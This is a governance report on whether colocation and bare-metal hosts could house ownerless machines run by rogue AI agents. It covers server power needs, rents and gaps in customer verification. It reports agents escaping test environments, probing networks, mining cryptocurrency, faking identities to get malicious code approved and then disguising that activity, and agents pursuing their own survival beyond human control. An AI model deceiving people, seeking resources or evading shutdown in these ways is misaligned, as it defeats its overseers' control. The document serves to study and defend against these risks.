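# Colocation and bare-metal hosting as places to run purchased AI hardware

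## Where purchased AI hardware can be run

An AI server is a computer that holds several accelerators, typically eight. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of large AI models. Anyone who buys an AI server needs a place to run it that can supply far more electricity and cooling than an office computer needs, and a network connection through which people can reach it. Colocation facilities are data centres that rent out space, power, cooling and a connection to customers who bring their own hardware. Bare-metal hosts own the machines and rent each one whole to one customer at a time.

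Companies have used colocation and bare-metal hosting for decades to run web servers and trading systems. Both matter to AI governance because proposals for checking who gets computing power mostly start from cloud rental, in which customers hire machines by the hour or month that they neither own nor see. Someone who buys the hardware outright does not have to pass such a check. The worry is that the buyer could be a rogue AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any developer or operator. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, describe what researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. An agent that did this would need machines to run on, and hosting providers control access to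 many of them.

### Four arrangements

The ways of running a large model differ in who holds the hardware, and also in what an outsider could learn about it.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machine | Who can log in | Who can touch it | Who pays for power | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | The provider | The customer; the provider usually controls a layer of software beneath | The provider's staff | The provider, out of the rental price | Account, payment, hours of use, load on the machine, network traffic |
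| Bare-metal server | The host | The customer, with full administrator rights; the host can usually restart or wipe the machine | Technicians of the host, or of the data centre where the host rents space | The host, out of the monthly price | Account, payment, traffic volume, power draw, hardware faults |
| Colocation | The customer | The customer and anyone to whom the customer gives access | The customer's visitors, and facility technicians who do paid work on request ("remote hands") | The facility pays the utility and bills the customer | Contract, payment, deliveries, visits, power draw, traffic volume if the facility supplies the line |
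| The buyer's own premises | The buyer | The buyer and anyone to whom the buyer gives access | Anyone whom the buyer or the landlord lets in | The buyer, directly or through the rent | There is no hosting provider; the utility can see consumption and the internet provider can see traffic |

A colocation facility knows less than a cloud provider about what a machine is doing, but more about its physical handling, because someone has to sign for the delivery and install the machine in a rack. A cloud customer can sign up, rent and cancel without meeting any of the provider's employees or having them handle anything the customer owns. This difference is the main reason to think colocation might add something to checks on cloud rental.

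Every provider that supplies a connection can observe its traffic to some degree, and that traffic can reveal some activity. In December 2025, researchers at a lab associated with the Chinese company Alibaba described an example involving an experimental agent named ROME. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the researchers' own training servers, both for attempts to probe internal network resources and for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The agent had also opened a hidden connection from a cloud machine to an outside computer.

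Alibaba Cloud could not tell from any of this conduct whether a person was responsible for the servers, and in this case several people were. An agent that spent its time answering questions for paying users would produce traffic much like any small AI company's. A colocation facility would probably have noticed less than Alibaba Cloud did, since colocation customers often run their own firewalls.

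### Machines that nobody controls

An ownerless machine is a running, paid-for machine that no living person or functioning organisation controls, even if a company is its owner on paper. Someone controls a machine if they know it is running, can decide to stop it, and would answer if the provider called. The host owns a rented machine, so "ownerless" there means that no such person or organisation controls the customer's account.

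The definition covers two situations. In the first, the provider has no owner on record, only an account, a payment and perhaps an e-mail address, with no verified name or a false one. In the second, the provider has a real company on record, which is listed in a public register, named in the contract and pays on time, but its people have gone or never had anything to do with the machine.

A company with nobody behind it can come about through fraud, if an agent pays people to lend their names to a sham start-up. It could also come about innocently, if a small firm folds, its staff move on, and an agent with access to the firm's bank account keeps paying the facility because its task is unfinished. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on self-sovereign agents, argues that an agent need not be conscious to do this, because a capable agent with a long-running objective may find it rational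 to keep the computing power, money and credentials it needs to pursue that objective.

A study by Ben Hayum for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses the same possibility under the name "sovereign agents", as Euronews reported in *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). Hayum distinguishes them from the "persistent agents" that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie cel mai mare pericol*, a Romanian account of the study, lists three ways an agent might become sovereign: someone instructs it to survive, someone gives it a task too long or too hard ever to end, or it concludes that its continued existence best serves its task. Sovereign agents and ownerless machines overlap only partly, because Hayum's term describes what an agent pursues,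 not whether anyone still owns the machine it runs on. If a bankrupt firm left a docile agent running, the machine would be ownerless, but the agent would not be sovereign in his sense.

Most customer checks can detect only a missing or false owner. The provider compares a name with an identity document or a register entry, looks for it on sanctions lists and confirms that the payment clears. A false name may fail at any of these steps, but a properly registered company passes them all because its documents are genuine. Asking for the beneficial owner (the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company) helps more, but the provider usually receives only a name and a shareholding. The named person may hold the shares without knowing that the machine exists. A provider that checks customers only at sign-up will also miss a company that becomes a shell a year later.

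To detect a company with nobody behind it, a provider would have to check periodically that a person understands what the machine is for and can make decisions about it. Correspondence alone, such as an exchange of e-mails, is weak evidence of that. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent looked up the people who maintained an open-source software project, invented several identities, and used them to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone else raised the alarm, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer was reviewing code and had no passports or company papers to inspect, so the test does not show that an agent could pass company verification.

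### The 2024 exchange on denying agents computing power

In a May 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that the AI safety field gave too little attention to agents that copy themselves, and called for a non-proliferation treaty. Much of his argument was economic. If a GPU costs one dollar an hour, an agent that can earn a dollar an hour without interruption can pay for itself, and any further earnings can pay for copies.

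Commenters on the post discussed whether anyone could cut such an agent off. One thought that the agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly fending off attempts to find them, and that more copies would make them easier to detect. The commenter granted that if the agents lived on the proceeds of crime, the crime would be hard to prevent, but said, without explaining how, that paying for compute would be "relatively easy to stop".

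Other participants doubted this. One replied that locking down legitimate supply would require stopping people from buying or renting servers with eight H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip of the day, which looked difficult. Another commenter said the agents would have to obtain GPUs, set them up and maintain them (unless they rented from a cloud), and evade law enforcement. This commenter said that many untracked GPUs were already in circulation, and that some sellers and renters asked for hardly any identification. The commenter also thought the agents could probably find colocation operators in many parts of the world who "don't ask too many questions". Even if every country strictly controlled such operators, the commenter argued, the agents could use ordinary office buildings, because running a finished model without training one takes comparatively little power. To evade law enforcement,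 the commenter imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks that states have rarely eliminated.

The same commenter claimed only that AI systems of roughly human ability "might be difficult to fully shut down", even against a concerted effort. The commenter did not claim that rogue agents could hold five per cent of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-resourced legitimate company. The world could probably shut them out of most of the supply, and their position would worsen as manufacturers handled newer chips with more care. The commenter also did not claim that these skills alone would let agents take over or do significant damage, or that self-replicating agents of modest ability should be a main focus of safety work.

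Given those limits, the two positions are closer than they first appear. The commenter who called payment easy to stop was thinking of agents that grow large enough to matter, and the commenter who wrote the longer reply conceded that the world could limit their scale. They disagreed about small operations, which are harder for hosting providers to stop because a check that catches nine in ten ownerless machines would limit the total but still leave some running.

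How small an operation could be depends on the model. Participants in the thread assumed a very large one, and one of them sketched the arithmetic:

- The model has about 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, which makes 10 terabytes, spread over 20 servers with eight H100s apiece.
- For each token (a word or part of a word) a server passes about 32 kilobytes to the next, so a link of one gigabyte per second carries at most some 30,000 tokens a second. The commenter halved this to allow for losses.
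- The model uses a quarter of its parameters for any one token. Each server then performs about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.75 quadrillion a second at the halved rate, roughly 20 to 25 per cent of its capacity.

The commenter judged such a link borderline and admitted to reconstructing the figures in haste. If the figures are right, the 20 servers could be spread across several buildings with good ordinary connections, and nobody at any one facility would see all 160 accelerators. But someone would have to buy, ship, install and repair the servers, and in the longer reply, recruited people handle the purchases and deliveries. Any recruit might become suspicious or be questioned by an investigator.

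Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about colocation operators in particular. The closest was a comment from someone who said they had rented three eight-H100 machines the week before "without any KYC" ("know your customer" identity checks). This single, unverified report concerns rented hardware, not purchased hardware.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the view that money is a real obstacle. On iLands, a commercial platform where AI agents must pay for their own computing power, 173 agents had gone dormant for lack of funds by September, Dagens PS reports in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. One agent offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75; by late September it had earned nothing and had resources for five more days. Another had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. An eight-GPU server costs $192 a day at Segerie's illustrative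 price. The iLands agents were trying to earn money honestly and in public, though, so their failures are weak evidence about an agent with stolen funds or a dead company's bank balance. Hayum proposes new laws to strengthen identity verification, cybersecurity and payment systems, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*.

An agent might avoid paying altogether by taking over other people's devices. Zhou and Freeman tested this on cheap hardware such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of device. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had to carry out the steps in sequence. If copies of an agent spread this way, there would be no central point from which to switch them all off.

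A network of hijacked devices would also have little computing power. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* cites Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf, a large botnet, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model but would have the combined power of at most about 40 H100s, the number in five ordinary AI servers. Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading among real consumer devices, and the one complete cycle in its tests ran on emulated devices with an unprotected port. An agent built on a large model would therefore still have reason to seek out proper servers, which need a building to house them.

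### Whether it has happened

No confirmed case of an ownerless machine in a hosting facility was publicly known by the end of November 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four kinds of rogue activity. He writes that agents have already broken into other systems and out of their own test environments, while full escape and the infiltration of organisations from within remain hypothetical. Seven weeks later, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, reviewed the year's headlines and found four kinds of story, none involving an ownerless hosted machine: a breakout from containment, a misconfigured evaluation, a flaw in how a host machine trusted an agent's output, and a controlled study.

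In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that the agents were running in OpenAI's internal test environment, so they had an operator throughout. Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, aimed for more independence. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could secure its own means of existence, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents' abilities were still limited at the time, though they have advanced considerably since.

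Criminals have so far run AI on victims' machines rather than on purchased hardware. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Symantec described an attack agent, set up by human operators, that looked for victims' exposed AI services and ran on them without paying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The researchers observed that this also kept the operators anonymous and let them avoid account bans, which suggests that accounts and payments hinder attackers somewhat.

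The most instructive near miss involved Tencent Cloud, the cloud business of the Chinese technology company Tencent. A volunteer group traced more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, to agents it believed were running on Tencent Cloud. The volunteers hid a tip about a free AI service in their preliminary report, and the agents wrote to the service's mailbox, which the volunteers controlled. On 16 October, Tencent's AI unit, Hunyuan, confirmed that the activity came from an evaluation of an outside model, in which the agents had browsed in ways nobody had planned. Someone had been responsible for the agents throughout, but the volunteers could establish who only from the operator's statement, even though they could observe what the agents did and believed they knew whose cloud the agents ran on.

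The absence of confirmed cases is only modest reassurance. In the incidents known by early August, as Transformer noted, developers and testers took at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months, to detect the unwanted behaviour, even though they had commissioned or were running the evaluations themselves. A hosting provider would have no complaint to investigate if an ownerless machine paid its bills and attacked nobody.

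## What an AI server needs from a building

How many providers a customer check would have to cover depends on how many buildings can run the hardware. A regulator could deal with each operator individually if only a few dozen specialised sites could power and cool an AI server. If most data centres could, the check would have to cover most of the industry, including small firms with a single site and no compliance staff.

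### Power and heat

The DGX H100 is NVIDIA's own server, with eight H100 accelerators and 640 GB of accelerator memory. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), roughly what seven portable room heaters use. The server turns nearly all of that electricity into heat, which the building has to remove. NVIDIA's user guide lists the heat output as 38,557 British thermal units an hour, or 11.3 kW, about a tenth more than the datasheet's maximum draw. A careful facility would plan for the higher number.

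The server uses conventional air cooling, so a data centre with a strong enough circuit and plenty of cold air needs no special plumbing. At 80 per cent speed, the server's fans push 1,105 cubic feet of air (about 31 cubic metres) from front to back every minute, and the surrounding air has to stay between 5 and 30 °C.

NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for DGX H100 clusters gives four servers per rack as typical, or about 41 kW, though lower densities are possible. If a building is short of cooling, the customer can spread the same servers across more racks and pay for the extra floor space, as NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* explains. A single server has to fit in one rack, so the practical minimum is a rack position that can supply and cool a little over 10 kW.

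One of the newest systems, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, is a full rack of 72 accelerators that work as one machine. It draws about 120 kW, according to *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, a set of unofficial exam notes. The notes are a weak source, because they also attribute all 10.2 kW of the DGX H100 to its accelerators, which account for only 5.6 kW at 700 watts each. But the figure is in line with *State of the Market* (2026), a half-yearly review by the property firm CBRE. CBRE puts current GPU hardware at 100 kW, compared with 3 to 10 kW for a rack of conventional servers, and says that only a closed loop of liquid can cool it.

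### What ordinary data centres can supply

The best recent evidence on ordinary racks comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveyed more than 800 owners and operators in April and May 2026. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common rack density is still 4 to 5 kW, as it has been for more than a decade. Typical rack density averaged 11 kW across sites, but 7.8 kW without the small number of sites where it exceeds 30 kW.

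A second survey gives a much higher average. AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, found 16 kW per rack in 2025 and 27 kW in 2026, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?*. The two surveys had different respondents, and a few very dense halls can raise any average. The spread across sites is more useful than either average for counting providers.

Bizo and Davis (2026) give that spread for the Uptime sample. Operators named the densest rack on their site:

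| Densest rack on site | Share of sites, 2026 | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kW | 25% | No DGX H100 at full power |
| 10–19 kW | 36% | One |
| 20–49 kW | 26% | Two to four |
| 50 kW or more | 13% | Four or more; a 120 kW liquid-cooled rack only at the top of this range |

About three-quarters of the sites therefore already run at least one rack that is dense enough, or very nearly dense enough, for an eight-H100 server. The sample includes data centres that companies run for themselves, so the share among colocation facilities may differ. Some sites in the lowest group could probably also take a server by leaving neighbouring racks empty.

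An AI server would still stand out a little, because the typical rack draws less than 10 kW at 69 per cent of sites. TeleGeography's *Data Center Research Service*, which tracks colocation prices for single cabinets, counts 4 kW as standard and 10 kW as high-density. A salesperson would notice a new customer asking for 10 kW in one cabinet, but could not infer much from it. About 60 per cent of the operators whom Donnellan and colleagues surveyed named business software such as databases as a reason for their densest racks, while 21 per cent named running finished AI models. High-performance computing and AI training are the most common reasons only for racks above 50 kW.

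### Prices and vacancy

Colocation companies usually charge by the kilowatt of capacity a customer reserves. At the end of 2025, the average asking rent in the main North American markets was $196.25 per kW a month for customers needing 250 to 500 kW, according to CBRE's *State of the Market* for the second half of 2025. It rose another 4.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, to about $205. Rents were near $120 in 2021, according to CBRE's research director in WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more* (2026). CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) forecasts an average above $215 for 2026.

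Those are wholesale prices, for customers who need at least 24 times the power of one DGX H100. Small customers pay more. In the second quarter of 2026, Digital Realty (2026), one of the largest colocation companies, signed new leases of up to one megawatt at an average of $293 per kW a month in the Americas and $280 worldwide. Its larger leases in the Americas averaged $156. These rents exclude electricity, because the company bills tenants separately for utilities.

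Very little colocation space is empty. Worldwide vacancy was 1.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 3.5 per cent a year earlier, according to figures from the analysis firm DatacenterHawk reported in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), an analysis for the property firm JLL, puts North American vacancy at a sustained 1 per cent. CBRE found 1.4 per cent across eight primary markets and only 0.2 per cent in Northern Virginia, the largest of them.

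A newcomer may still find space despite these low percentages, because one server needs very little power. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists the capacity still available in each of the eight markets, from 39.6 megawatts around Dallas down to 1.1 in Hillsboro, Oregon. The total is 148 megawatts, enough for more than 14,000 DGX H100s, and even Hillsboro could power about a hundred. Some landlords would refuse to divide a large vacant block into single racks, so less than the total is available to small customers. The shortage is worst for large blocks. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) notes that even 5 to 10 megawatts in one place has become difficult to find in Northern Virginia.

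### From model size to monthly bill

To run a model, a server has to hold its weights (the numbers that training produced) in accelerator memory, with room left for the text it is processing. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, a size typical of large openly available models:

- At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take 1.05 TB. One DGX H100 holds 640 GB, so the model needs two, which leaves 230 GB of working memory.
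- At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 525 GB. They fit in one server with 115 GB to spare, at some cost in accuracy and with a tighter limit on how many long conversations the model can handle at once.

One server at 10.2 kW would cost $2,990 a month in rent at Digital Realty's average rate for small leases in the Americas. The cost of electricity depends on the building's overhead. Donnellan and colleagues found an average power usage effectiveness of 1.52, meaning that a site draws 1.52 kW for every kilowatt that reaches the computers. At that ratio, electricity adds $1,130 over a 730-hour month at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $4,120 is about 70 cents per accelerator-hour, compared with one dollar in Segerie's illustration of a self-funding agent. This excludes the price of the server. A single-rack customer might well pay more than the average rate, and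 installation and network connections usually cost extra.

Newer accelerators reduce the number of servers needed. Holding the 8-bit weights in one eight-chip server takes just over 131 GB of memory per chip. The H100 has 80 GB, while its successor, the H200, has 141 GB and draws about the same power. One H200 server can therefore replace two H100 servers for half the bill, though it leaves only 78 GB of working memory. The later B200 has about 180 GB, which leaves nearly 400 GB free across the server. According to the exam notes, each B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so a server with eight of them draws 2.4 kW more than the H100 server, for a total of at least 12.6 kW. This is still far below the 41 kW per rack in NVIDIA's air-cooled clusters.

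The largest case is the 10-trillion-parameter model from the 2024 exchange, spread over 20 H100 servers. Each server would hold 500 GB of weights and have 140 GB left over. Together they would draw 204 kW. They would fill five racks at NVIDIA's usual density, or 20 ordinary racks with one server each. With the 5 TB of 4-bit weights and 8 to 12 servers assumed earlier in the exchange, the draw would be 82 to 122 kW.

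The commenter who sketched the 20-server version worried mainly about the slow link between servers, which would limit them to about a quarter of their computing capacity at best. The commenter added that the limit "might become quite harsh" with a patchier connection or a model that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. Such a model requires less arithmetic per token, but each server still has to pass on the same amount of data, so it spends more of its time waiting. The customer would be paying for 204 kW of reserved capacity while most of the hardware's speed went unused.

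A liquid-cooled rack avoids the slow link because its 72 accelerators are wired directly together. To hold the same 10 TB, each accelerator needs about 139 GB of memory, and current chips have more than that. The customer would need one rack drawing 120 kW instead of 20 servers drawing 204 kW in total.

| Model | Hardware | Power | Rent per month | Electricity per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
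| 1.05 trillion parameters, 4-bit | One H100 server | 10.2 kW | $2,990 | $1,130 | $4,120 |
| 1.05 trillion, 8-bit | Two H100 servers | 20.4 kW | $5,980 | $2,260 | $8,240 |
| 1.05 trillion, 8-bit | One H200 server | 10.2 kW | $2,990 | $1,130 | $4,120 |
| 1.05 trillion, 8-bit | One B200 server | At least 12.6 kW | $3,690 | $1,400 | $5,090 |
| 10 trillion, 8-bit | 20 H100 servers | 204 kW | $59,770 | $22,640 | $82,410 |
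| 10 trillion, 8-bit | One liquid-cooled rack | About 120 kW | $35,160 | $13,320 | $48,480 |

All rows use the same rent, electricity price and overhead. The rent in the last row is probably too low, since CBRE reports that operators charge more for space with liquid cooling and high rack power.

### Which facilities a check would have to cover

Most ordinary data centres can house the one or two servers that a trillion-parameter model needs. A check aimed at installations of this size would have to cover most colocation providers, and it would still miss a server in an office with upgraded wiring. The 20-server installation does not need a specialised building either, if the customer accepts one server per rack. But it is a large order for a retail customer. Digital Realty signed 26.1 megawatts of small leases worldwide in the second quarter, and a 204 kW lease for this installation would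 have made up nearly 1 per cent of that.

Only the liquid-cooled rack greatly limits the choice of building. Thirteen per cent of the sites in the Uptime sample have a rack of 50 kW or more, and fewer can supply 120 kW. NVIDIA certifies some data centres as suitable for its systems, under the name NVIDIA DGX-Ready. A regulator could start from that list, although buyers can use other sites. Converting an air-cooled building to liquid cooling can take more than six months, according to CBRE, so a customer who needs a conversion has to deal with the operator's engineers for a long time before the machine runs.

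This narrowing may not last, since the share of sites with at least one rack of 30 kW or more rose from 19 to 24 per cent in a year, and CBRE describes conversions as increasingly popular. Older air-cooled servers will keep working in ordinary buildings. A rule limited to specialised facilities would cover the newest and most powerful machines but leave out the H100 servers already in circulation.

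### Whether scarcity makes providers choosier

With so little space to let, providers could turn away customers they know nothing about. Some landlords at the top of the market are doing this. CBRE reports that data-centre owners are becoming more selective and favour tenants with strong credit, partly because so many of their tenants are already AI companies. Its midyear outlook says that some landlords serve only the world's largest technology companies, while others lease significant capacity to tenants with weaker credit.

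This evidence concerns leases of many megawatts, where a tenant's failure could leave a whole building empty. A one-rack customer who stops paying costs the provider a few thousand dollars a month, and in a market this tight the provider can soon rent out the rack again. Small customers also pay nearly twice as much per kilowatt as large ones, which makes them attractive. Digital Realty's second-quarter sales of small leases and network connections exceeded $100 million for the first time, which the company presented as a success. Equinix (2026), another of the largest colocation companies, reported record bookings for the third quarter and credited strong demand and rising prices.

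Scarcity raises the cost of staying. CBRE finds that US operators increasingly require tenants to pay for at least 60 to 85 per cent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. An ownerless machine that stood partly idle under such a contract would use up its money faster. But the provider would earn about as much from a neglected machine as from a busy one, so it would have less financial reason to ask what had happened to the customer. Providers that become choosier mostly check credit more closely, which shows whether a customer can pay but not whether a person is in control.

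## Checking the customer before signing a contract

Landlords who lease whole halls study a tenant's finances closely. Customers who want one rack or one server go through a shorter check, which depends a good deal on how they buy. Colocation customers usually deal with a salesperson and sign a contract for a year or more. Bare-metal customers can often order a machine on a web page and log in within hours.

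Providers mostly choose their own checks. An article in DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, says data-centre managers have no legal duty to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but urges them to vet customers as strictly as financial institutions do. The article promotes a company that sells vetting software, which is a reason to discount its advice, but such a company would gain nothing by understating what the law requires.

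### A colocation contract

Colocation operators negotiate contracts individually, so their checks on customers vary. The steps below are usual, but an operator may shorten them for a small customer.

The customer starts by asking for a quote. A salesperson needs to know how many racks the customer wants, how much power each will draw, what network connections the customer needs, and for how long. Some salespeople also ask what the equipment is for. The answers show that the customer can describe what it needs. If the exchange takes place entirely by e-mail, the salesperson learns little about who is writing, and a salesperson with a target to meet has little reason to ask more.

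The operator then checks the company's credit, typically by buying a report from a credit agency or asking for the company's accounts. A good report shows that the company exists and has paid its bills. A young company has no such record, so the operator may ask for a deposit or a director's personal guarantee. A director who has promised to cover the rent personally has a strong reason to know that the server exists and to answer when the operator calls. A deposit shows only that the company has money, and three months' rent on a single H100 server would come to about $9,000 at the average rate for small leases.

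Sanctions screening comes next, or happens at the same time. The operator checks the names of the company and its directors against government lists of people and firms it is barred from doing business with. These prohibitions apply to data centres, like most other businesses, so an operator has reason to screen every customer. A clear result means only that the name is not on a list, and an invented name will usually pass too.

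Next, someone with authority to bind the company signs the contract. A careful operator looks up the signatory in the company register. Many contracts now carry electronic signatures, which show that someone with access to the signatory's e-mail approved the document, and the operator infers that this person was the signatory.

Lastly, the customer names the people who may enter the building and those who may order work from its technicians. The names are unverified until those people show identification at the door.

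Most new colocation customers go through some version of all five steps. Operators are most thorough with customers who might not pay.

### An online bare-metal order

Bare-metal hosts handle many more small orders and automate much of the work. Two hosts that publish their procedures make nearly opposite choices about which customers to ask for documents.

Netrouting's *Verify Your Account (KYC / KYB)* (2026) describes how the host screens every customer but asks only some for proof. ("KYB" means "know your business".) The host compares each customer's name and company name with EU and US sanctions lists when the customer opens the account, at every order and payment, after any change of details, and at regular intervals. It also checks whether the billing country matches the card's country and the country the customer connects from. For business customers, its verification contractor searches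 for bad press and for politically exposed persons (people who hold prominent public office). Customers do not have to do anything for these checks and may not notice them.

Netrouting asks for verification only when one of its rules applies, such as when an order exceeds a certain size, the billing country is one it treats with extra care, a screening result needs a human decision, or a staff member has recorded a reason. Resellers must always verify before their first service starts. Netrouting holds any order that needs verification and charges nothing in the meantime. It automatically refuses an order only if the billing address is in a country it may not serve. Staff review every other adverse result.

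Verification differs for individuals and companies. An individual photographs an identity document, completes a short liveness check (a camera test that a real person is present and matches the photograph) and enters codes that the contractor has sent by e-mail and text message. A business instead confirms who is acting for it and checks its registration details, most of which the contractor has already filled in from public registers. As the guide describes it, a company can therefore complete verification without anyone showing their face, which is the most important gap in the procedure for an ownerless machine in a company's name. Netrouting could narrow this gap by asking the company's representative to take the same liveness check as an individual.

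Server.net's *Customer Verification & KYC Policy*, from a UK-registered host with servers across Europe, requires all new customers to confirm an e-mail address and a phone number, pay, and then submit a government photo ID and a live selfie. The host starts the service only after they pass. It may later ask for proof of address, company papers or an account of how the customer plans to use the servers. The undated policy also allows the host to suspend "unverified accounts" after an abuse complaint, although unverified customers should have no service to suspend. The phrase may refer to older accounts.

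Both hosts also use some form of automated risk assessment. Such software combines signals such as the customer's payment method, order pattern and location, and flags unusual combinations. Server.net lists all three among the factors in its decisions, and reserves the right to decline a customer without giving a reason. Netrouting does not always disclose which rule led to a refusal, because an explanation would help someone evade later checks.

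| Check | Colocation, usual practice | Netrouting | Server.net | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Every customer | Every customer, repeatedly | Refuses customers from listed countries | The name or country given is not barred |
| Payment | Every customer | Every customer | Every customer | A payment account exists and has funds |
| Credit | Most customers | Not described | Not described | The company has a record of paying |
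| E-mail and phone codes | Uncommon | Individuals, if a rule applies | Every new customer | The customer can receive messages |
| Photo ID and live camera check | Uncommon before the first visit | Individuals, if a rule applies | Every new customer | A document exists and a living person matches it |
| Company registration | Nearly every customer | Businesses, if a rule applies | On request | A company exists |
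| Intended use | Often, in the sales conversation | Not described | On request | The customer can give a plausible account |

No check in the table shows that a living person controls the machine. The camera check comes closest because it requires a person to be present, but only for a few minutes at sign-up. That person may be acting for someone else, or may leave the company the following month.

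Netrouting's policy also shows how a customer check can become outdated. The host asks a verified customer to verify again only if the name, company or country on the account changes, and two such changes within 48 hours lock the account until a staff member reviews it. This protects customers against someone who takes over an account and alters it. But if all of a company's staff leave and nobody edits the account, the host does not ask for verification again. It continues to screen the customer against sanctions lists, but it checks the same name each time.

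Even if the unverified forum anecdote from 2024 about three eight-H100 machines rented "without any KYC" is accurate, the host may not have been lax. Netrouting screens customers' names and compares their billing details, but doesn't ask for documents unless a rule flags the customer. An order that large might, however, have exceeded Netrouting's size limit, which the guide does not disclose.

A size limit is a sensible place to start, because AI servers are among the most expensive machines a host rents out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on computing providers' role in AI regulation, notes that providers already collect a wide range of customer data for billing, and judges identity verification feasible, with strong caveats. Few customers need enough hardware to run frontier AI efficiently, so providers could use the more involved checks found in other industries. That reasoning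 is weaker for a single eight-chip server, because many ordinary companies rent one, and a host that wanted to catch small installations would have to run those checks on many more customers.

### Why a registered company can pass

To find out who is behind a company, a provider has to ask for its beneficial owners. In many countries these are the individuals who hold more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or who control the company in some other way. If a shareholder is itself a company, the provider asks who owns that company, and repeats this until it reaches named people. It can then check the names against a register, ask for identity documents and screen each person against sanctions lists.

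*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) traces the requirement to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Governments that follow its standards must be able to identify the individuals who control a company, so that investigators know whom to question after a crime.

A small software firm's only shareholder might have moved abroad and stopped reading the firm's mail. The firm's answers to the provider's questions would all be true, but the provider would still have no evidence that anyone knew about the server.

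A provider can't rely on checking a customer's directors instead of its owners. Allred and colleagues explain that the directors of a shell company, which produces no goods or services, formally carry out legal duties for the owner but have nothing to manage in practice. A provider who phoned one of them would reach a real director who might know nothing about the machine.

A host that fills in its forms from public registers, as Netrouting's contractor does, also copies any errors in them. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the public ownership registers championed by the UK and the EU required owners to declare themselves but demanded no proof. The UK register contained a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. The UK has since passed a law that requires directors and owners to verify their identity, which should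 remove such entries. The law would not help with the software firm above, whose entry is accurate.

A provider could get better evidence of who controls the server by contacting the named owner, using contact details it found independently, and asking what the server does and who can switch it off. A half-hour call costs little compared with a month's rent. Server.net's optional question about intended use collects some of this information, though probably only in writing.

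### The checks that nine agencies recommended in 2025

*Bulletproof Defense* (CISA, 2025) advises internet service providers and network defenders on bulletproof hosts, which knowingly rent to criminals and resist complaints. Nine government agencies from six countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it in November 2025. Bulletproof hosts increasingly resell equipment and connections leased from legitimate companies, and the agencies want those companies to find out who is leasing from them.

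CISA and its partners recommend that internet service providers collect and vet identifying information before they accept a customer. The advice is voluntary, and lists items that may be helpful:

- personal data and authenticated proof of identity
- banking details, which the customer can confirm by making a payment of one cent
- a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) and other company details
- a verification code that the customer has to send to the provider.

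A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial transactions. The organisation that issues it checks the company against an official register, and the company has to renew it every year. An up-to-date LEI is slightly better evidence than an old register extract, because it shows that a person or software has kept the company's paperwork current. It doesn't show who runs the company.

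The one-cent payment links the customer to a bank account whose holder the bank should have identified. This lets the host rely on the bank's identity check at almost no cost. The check's value depends on how carefully banks examine companies, and there is now experimental evidence on this.

Hosts normally send a verification code to the customer, as Netrouting and Server.net do. CISA refers to *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012), in which the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus advised hosts to display a code instead and have the customer send it in. This tests whether the customer can send messages, since criminals often used disposable addresses and phone numbers that could only receive them.

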